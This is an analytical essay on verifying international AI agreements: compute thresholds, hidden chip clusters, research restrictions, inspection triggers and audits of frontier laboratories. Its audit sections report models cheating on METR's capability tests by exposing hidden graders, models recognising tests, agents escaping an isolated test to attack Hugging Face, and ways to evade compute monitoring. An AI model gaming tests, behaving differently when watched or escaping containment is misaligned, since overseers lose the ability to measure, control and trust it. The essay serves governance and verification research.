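At half use, the cluster takes about 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which a run needs approval, and about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume the chips use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. The draft counts operations in whichever way gives the higher total, so a run with 8-bit numbers would reach the legal limits in those shorter times.

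A developer using one small cluster would need a very long time to reach the upper limit, but could pass the lower limit within about two weeks. Inspectors would probably never find out, so for runs of that size the treaty depends mostly on developers' honesty and on informers.

Several small clusters could also work together. Ten clusters of 16 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about five months if coordination did not slow them down. The draft treats chips networked to work together as one cluster, so this would be a breach, but an inspector visiting any one room would find a lawful number of chips. The 1946 plan had a similar problem with small research reactors, which were harmless individually but not together.

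In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that splitting training across many sites will lose little efficiency. If that is true, governments would have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Most AI chips would be in declared data centres, lawfully running existing models for customers. The uranium comparison helps much less at these sites, because inspectors would have to find out whether the owner is also using the chips to train new models.

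*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent sources of evidence. The three technical ones are security features inside the chips, taps on their network cables, and attached sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These are the closest to ready for use, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Violators could probably evade the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

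The table sets out the main methods, with estimates of readiness made in 2024 and 2025.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | That declared chips stay where they are | Now, if states allow access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Any kind of violation | Now, with uncertain results |
| Slow network links between groups of chips | That the chips can run models but not train large ones efficiently | Soon, with minor changes to existing equipment |
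| Secure devices attached to chips | That the work matches what the operator declared | Under two years to design and test one type |
| Re-running a sample of the declared work | That the operator's records are true | Needs a computing centre that both sides trust |
| Strong security features inside chips | What each chip has been doing | Two to five years |

In a method called compute accounting, the operator logs every job, inspectors re-run a sample to check the log, and the operator then shows that too little chip time is left for a forbidden run. This resembles the material balance at a plutonium plant and has the same weakness, which is that a small diversion is hard to detect in a large total. For example, 10,000 H100s at full speed perform about 7.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP is only 1.3 per cent of that, so inspectors would have to account for nearly 99 per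 cent of the chips' time to rule out such a run. With the limit of 10^27 FLOP that Forethought proposes, the same data centre would need more than three years to break the rule, and rough accounts would be enough.

Slow network links are a simpler safeguard. They would hinder training much more than serving customers, because chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that serve customers send out mostly text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a slow connection to everything else. An owner could undo the restriction by replacing the cables, much as denatured fuel could be restored in 1946, so inspectors would have to guard them. Someone might also invent a training method that needs less communication between chips.

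Banning all large-scale training at a site has a practical advantage over permitting some of it, because inspectors can enforce the ban by limiting the speed of the cables between computers, without learning anything about the customers' work. If some large-scale training is lawful there, the cables have to be fast, and inspectors need to examine the training itself.

Where inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off. This puts the burden of proof on the owner and spares inspectors a difficult judgement, but it could shut down services that hospitals and banks rely on. The draft also allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres. This is probably unavoidable, but it gives a government that wants to hide a training run a reason to put it at such a site.

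Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They think projects in which states pool resources can be verified today, because members of a shared institution can normally see how it uses what they contribute. A monopoly requires both kinds of verification, and checking what the joint body does is much easier than checking that everyone else is abstaining from forbidden training.

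*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic, because inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology. The disagreement is partly about politics. Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty might have to cover the secret computing of armies and intelligence agencies, which are unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors. Their assumption seems safer for an agreement between rivals.

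### The drifting line

Better training methods would weaken the limit even if inspectors found every chip. Unlike the uranium-235 needed for a bomb, the computing needed to train an equally capable model falls each year. If it keeps falling by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP five years from now would produce a model that would take 3^5, or 243, times as much computing today, about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

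The table shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s at 50% utilization, would take to match a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 54 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 18 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 6 days |

By the fifth year a single H100 could do the job in about three months.

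The threefold rate comes from a study that Ho and colleagues published in March 2024, and the result depends heavily on it. If efficiency only doubled each year, the same amount of computing would do 32 times as much after five years, and the 16 chips would need 46 days. If efficiency quadrupled each year, the factor would be 1,024 and the chips would need less than a day and a half. Progress is also uneven. The same study estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

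The study also predates the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024, which can give better answers by computing for longer during use. Daley points out that this can add new abilities without a new training run. A limit on training compute would not cover these gains.

Officials could lower the limits as methods improved, but they would have to search for smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think doing so would be wrong in any case.

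### Restricting research

The MIRI draft's restrictions on research would be hard to enforce, because algorithms leave little physical evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a study by Barnett of the innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest unmonitored cluster, and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the computing that would require approval. Scher considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable.

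Some AI research needs large amounts of computing. Developers report that many ideas that work in small experiments do poorly in large ones, so a hidden team limited to small experiments might invent many methods without learning which were useful. This would slow the team down, and running larger experiments would make it easier to find. But if a treaty missed half of the innovations, they would still reduce the computing needed to train a forbidden model.

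The research rule is a standard, so inspectors would again have to judge the purpose of the work. The draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and encourages work on applications such as medical diagnosis. But a hospital team might find a way to train its scan-reading program with a third of the computation, and that method might also improve general-purpose models, whether or not the team intended it.

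*Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, another version of the same rule, leaves less to argue about because it restricts more. It covers any improvement to frontier model methods that would make the models more capable or efficient, as well as all research on kinds of AI other than machine learning. But it also restricts a good deal of harmless work. Under both versions, officials can later change what counts as restricted.

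The draft partly restores a bright line by keeping a list of approved techniques. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only these, so an unlisted technique in the code is a breach, whatever its inventor intended. But inspectors have to read the code to find one, and smaller runs, where many new methods begin, are exempt.

AI researchers are easier to find than algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Their draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The consultants of 1946 also expected inspectors to keep track of scientists, and considered this one objection to relying on inspection alone.

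Scher lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, search warrants from an international judge, and polygraph tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable. An AI system could also screen a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. But the company might fool the system, and inspectors would have to make sure it received all the relevant code.

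Criminal penalties would probably deter most researchers. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenth of the effort would make a given amount of computing only about 1.7 times as useful after five years, instead of 243 times. The assumption that progress would slow in proportion is crude, partly because AI systems, whose copies are easier to hide than people, may soon do much of the research themselves.

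A joint body could make the research rule easier to enforce. If its own staff worked on frontier models, they would be more likely to recognise a new method in someone else's code. The consultants of 1946 hoped the Authority's engineers would have the same advantage. But the body's discoveries would be worth stealing, and a stolen method would make every unmonitored cluster more dangerous.

### When better monitoring looks like spying

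Daley argued in August 2026 that better monitoring technology may make an agreement less likely, because it also lets inspectors learn more about matters unrelated to the treaty. His example is a treaty under which the United States and China must declare large training runs and let monitors check them. To check a run, a monitor may need to know how many chips a data centre has and how busy they are. That information could reveal how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and which sites do military work.

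Better analysis also extracts more information from seemingly harmless records. A series of reports that state only whether a laboratory complied might reveal how often it runs experiments. A government has to consider what its rival's future AI systems could learn from data the rival stores today.

Daley describes a feedback loop. A state that fears spying releases less data, so its rival has more doubt that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the rival country use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Coe and Vaynman had already argued that the access needed to detect cheating can exceed what a state will tolerate. Daley adds that advances in analysis can change both how much access is needed and how much a state will tolerate.

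The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it on an AI treaty. The history of arms control only partly supports it. Fear of spying led American officials to withdraw their own proposal for missile inspections in the 1980s, but the joint measurements of nuclear tests in 1988 reduced suspicion.

Daley wants to slow the loop by separating the evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected state could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. He also wants trusted experts to test ways of cheating in advance, so that opponents cannot present every imaginable trick as proof that the treaty is worthless. He admits that nobody knows whether monitors could separate the evidence well enough when one of the parties is a hostile government.

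He also points out that monitors provide no warning if they find a forbidden run only after the owner has trained and copied the model. The MIRI draft would have difficulty providing warning in time. An accused state has five days to answer an initial complaint and, once an inspection is ordered, another 24 hours to admit the inspectors. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two days. Inspectors would therefore have to find the cluster before the run began, so the rule on undeclared chips matters more than the rule on training.

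### Inspections without an accuser

The MIRI draft requires both the United States and China to approve a short-notice inspection, so either could block one at its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule. Any member can demand such an inspection, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this rule.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose inspections that do not require an accusation. A new international inspectorate would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and an unusual pattern in the data would automatically give it the right to inspect. They argue that states tend not to demand inspections when a great power protects the suspect.

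A proposal from a research event at Uppsala University draws on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Inspectors from international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to each other. This supports having a permanent monitoring staff, but it is not evidence that automatic triggers would work.

Such a trigger is a bright-line rule for the inspectors themselves. It would avoid delays like those of the IAEA's Board, which several times put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. But somebody has to decide how unusual a pattern must be to set off the trigger.

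Suppose the inspectorate checks 2,000 data centres every month and gets a false alarm from 1 per cent of the compliant ones. That would produce about 240 false alarms a year, while the MIRI draft allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country. A less sensitive trigger could reduce the false alarms to about 24, but it would also miss more real violations. Governments would have to weigh these risks, much as the superpowers did in 1963 when they argued over whether to allow three inspections or seven. The trigger would also do little to detect a small hidden cluster, because its 11 kilowatts would hardly stand out on a power grid.

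The inspectorate would also need people who can tell false alarms from real violations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

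## Auditing many permitted AI laboratories

Under a permit system, laboratories could train frontier models as long as auditors judged the work safe enough. Inspectors could easily find the main laboratories, because the companies that own them advertise their models. They would find it harder to decide whether each laboratory had met the safety standard.

### What an auditor has to judge

An auditor would probably start from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists four arguments a developer might make.

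| Argument | What the developer claims | What the auditor has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model is too weak to cause a catastrophe | Whether the tests brought out everything it can do |
| Control | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe whatever the model did | Whether the safeguards work and stay switched on |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but will behave well | Whether its conduct in tests predicts its conduct elsewhere |
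| Deference | Trustworthy AI advisers consider the system safe | Whether the advisers deserve that trust |

The argument from inability is the easiest to check. A weak model is a little like the denatured fuel of 1946, harmless because of its properties rather than because someone is monitoring it. But as models improve, fewer frontier developers will be able to make this argument, and the others all require predictions about behaviour.

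An auditor also has to judge security, whichever safety argument the developer makes, because someone who stole the model could ignore every condition in the safety case. Each case covers only certain uses. A developer approved to use a model in its own research would need a new case before letting the model run a pharmaceutical company.

METR, a non-profit organisation, tests frontier models and reviews what developers claim about them. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, assessors should study a company's internal incidents and ask whether its training may have suppressed signs of something worse. They should also ask whether its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Outsiders can do very little of this without the company's private records.

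### How many audits

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Epoch AI, a research institute, had identified more than 30 such models by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Growth from about 30 models to between 103 and 306 in three and a half years means 21 to 79 new models a year. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. If every new model needed 11 weeks of work on each of METR's three subjects, the auditors would need 13 to 50 teams. At six people per team, 50 teams would be about 300 people, the number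 of inspectors the consultants of 1946 expected a single enrichment plant to need.

This estimate is crude, and good auditors would be expensive to hire, but a few hundred people is not an unreasonable size for an international inspectorate. The bigger question is whether they could reach reliable conclusions.

### Measuring what a model can do

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

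The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The lowest figure put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, American and Soviet officials argued for years over a measurement that was uncertain by a factor of two.

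A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work, though it might have done the work if it hadn't found the answer first. Breaking into the grading system is also a dangerous ability, so a safety auditor can hardly record the attempt as simply a failure.

METR considered none of the numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI progress. That conclusion was probably right, but a trend is least useful for judging a model that departs from it, which is the kind an auditor most needs to catch.

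Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had already saturated by August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's report. When models score near the maximum on a test, it no longer shows how much better one is than another.

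### Conduct inside and outside a test

Judging a model's conduct raises a different problem, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16 per cent of samples from Apollo's alignment tests, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or may only have mentioned them less often.

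Suppose that a model sabotages one task in 100 in ordinary use, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43 per cent of tests, an auditor who runs 500 of them has a 94 per cent chance of seeing sabotage at least once. If it recognises 99 per cent, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The chance would be the same for a much safer model that recognises no tests and sabotages one task in 10,000. In both cases the auditor would usually see no sabotage and could not tell the two models apart.

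METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Checking for that would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which the usual pre-release tests do not provide.

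Tests can also cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

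Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. An auditor relying on OpenAI's account between those dates would have learned nothing useful. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported.

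Under a permit system, dozens of laboratories might run tests like these, so auditors would have to inspect the test environments as well as the results. However, both companies published what had happened, and OpenAI let METR investigate, while a government that trained a model in secret would probably do neither.

### Two years of audits at Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its safety arguments more often than most developers have, so its record shows what audits can achieve when a company cooperates.

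In October 2025 METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. The next year METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. The review seems to have had some effect, because METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report.

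Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is, the report also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which the company had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers that screen for dangerous content. A safety case that relied on those classifiers would have been wrong for most of a year, even if nobody had lied.

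The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just under 2 and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

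A permit that forbade a twofold acceleration would have led to the same sort of dispute as the 150-kiloton limit, since even reviewers who had seen a good deal of evidence had to judge whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and read the company's policy to mean that its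 "dramatic acceleration" threshold had been crossed.

Outsiders can't check these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but thought the company had made the right call. His reason is serious, because an AI auditor may learn how to build the next model sooner, much as Coe and Vaynman worried that arms inspectors would learn where to aim an attack.

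Most of the acceleration showed up in models that Anthropic had not released, including three that finished training between July and October 2026. An auditor who tested only released models would have missed it. METR had already begun to assess whole companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Each company decided which of its private information METR could publish.

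In several of these exercises, the company also had some power over what was published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report using only Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. OpenAI had a legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts free use of the companies' models.

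METR often reached conclusions the companies did not welcome, so there is little sign that any of this swayed it. But a rival government would have less reason to trust it. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept an assurance about Anthropic from an American organisation that cannot show them its evidence, and American officials would feel the same about a Chinese auditor.

### Why compute stands in for a safety case

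*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an ideal rule under which an international body would have to approve a safety case before anyone developed a dangerous system. It concentrates instead on training compute thresholds, because researchers still understand AI safety too poorly to say what such a body should approve. Large training runs are a rough sign of danger, and inspectors might be able to measure them.

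This does not mean that inspectors could learn nothing from a safety case. An appendix describes how they could check that a developer was following one:

- They could re-run parts of the declared training to confirm that the developer had trained the model as it claimed.
- They could test the model inside secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, so that the developer could not swap in a different model.
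- If the model stayed in a few guarded data centres, they could confirm that its safeguards were running on every copy.

Most of the technology is immature, so for now inspectors would need to read the developer's code. The approach would probably work with the right tools, but it cannot show that the safety case is good. A developer could follow an approved plan exactly and still produce a dangerous model if the plan was wrong.

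The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* draws a similar distinction. Inspectors could soon verify how much computing a developer uses and whether it carries out its declared safety tests, but many properties of the models are hard to verify even for the people who built them.

A permit system also needs most of the compute monitoring that a ban needs, to detect anyone training a frontier model without a safety case. A ban on national frontier training would remove the audits of permitted laboratories but leave the search for hidden clusters largely unchanged.

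### In favour of permits

The strongest reasons to choose permits are commercial and political, and have little to do with verification. Thousands of firms adapt frontier models to their own purposes, and a permit system would let many developers compete to serve them. It would also require governments and companies to give up much less than a monopoly would. In early November 2026 Anthropic was preparing an initial public offering that ETV Bharat thought could be the largest ever. A treaty that handed the company's main business to an international body would face fierce opposition from its investors, and probably from the American government.

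Permitted laboratories also give auditors baseline knowledge similar to what inspectors had at Natanz. METR learned about Anthropic's unreleased models, its staff's views and its rate of progress because the laboratory was open and willing to talk.

Governments have already started to build a permit system of sorts:

- Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, fine the developer and order it to withdraw the model. These powers mainly concern models on the European market, and so they fit unreleased ones badly.
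- Illinois has an audit requirement.
- OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the American government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).
- On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The companies have also widened auditors' access. From 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. This addresses one of the main complaints about the earlier reviews, although the company can presumably withdraw the invitation.

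None of these measures would let one government audit another's laboratories, but they do give auditors experience, and an international inspectorate would need to recruit people with that experience.

### Judging a whole company

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how such an inspectorate might reach its conclusions. Roughly once a year, the IAEA evaluates each state's nuclear programme as a whole. It compares the state's declarations with what inspectors have collected and with other information, such as satellite images, news reports and tips from other governments. A false declaration therefore has to agree with several independent sources to go undetected.

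Krawec examined 24 of the tools the IAEA uses for this, looked for an AI equivalent of each, and rated how feasible it would be. She discussed three in detail.

The most feasible measure is a database of public information. The IAEA's database searches for relevant news, scientific papers and social media posts. It adds new material twice a day and ranks it by likely importance, and analysts then keep or discard each item. Researchers could build one for AI without asking any company or government. A voluntary reporting scheme, in which developers would disclose information such as incidents and the results of attempts to break their safeguards, rated medium for feasibility. A confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre rated low because it requires an authority that can compel companies to report.

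The tools that are easier to set up would reveal less about a company with something to hide. A database of public information would have contained little about Anthropic's unreleased models. A chip inventory could show that a rack is missing, but no authority exists to demand one.

METR's work at Anthropic shows why comparing sources is still a good idea. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. Benchmark scores were rising only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, since they measure different things, but an auditor who had only the staff's answers might have greatly overestimated the change.

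The IAEA can also measure what it is looking for in a standard unit, an advantage Krawec's AI version would lack. Its analysts check whether a state has diverted nuclear material, and 8 kilograms of plutonium is the same amount in every country. An AI inspectorate could compare a company's declarations with its chips and electricity bills, and might catch a false statement about computing, but it would have no comparable unit for how dangerous a model is.

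### Auditing the joint body

An international monopoly would end the audits of other laboratories, but it would not make its own training safe. Its staff would still have to measure what a model can do, predict how it will behave outside a test and prevent theft. Their models could cheat and recognise tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

The 1946 plan had less of this problem. Much of the danger from plutonium depended on who held it, so giving it to an international agency was a safeguard. Scher and colleagues argue that a frontier model may be dangerous whoever holds it.

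A monopoly would still have fewer chances to go wrong. Suppose that 20 permitted laboratories each have a 2 per cent chance a year of training a catastrophic model that auditors wrongly approve. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one laboratory will do so in a given year is 33 per cent. A monopoly with the same 2 per cent risk would be much safer, though the larger training runs in Forethought's plan might be riskier. In this example, the monopoly is safer unless its own annual risk is above 33 per cent, leaving aside any laboratories that escape the ban.

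An international monopoly might also be easier to audit. The auditors could work at one organisation all year, and it would have no competitors to hide its methods from. Anthropic's reason for cutting METR's evidence would then not apply among the monopoly's members, though they would still want to keep the methods from everyone else.

Choosing the auditors would be harder. Member governments would have paid for the project and would want its benefits, and in Forethought's version the United States would hold a majority of the votes. An outside auditor could, like METR in 2025, be allowed to read the documents but need the audited organisation's consent to publish. The project's own engineers would know its models best, but they would be auditing their own work.
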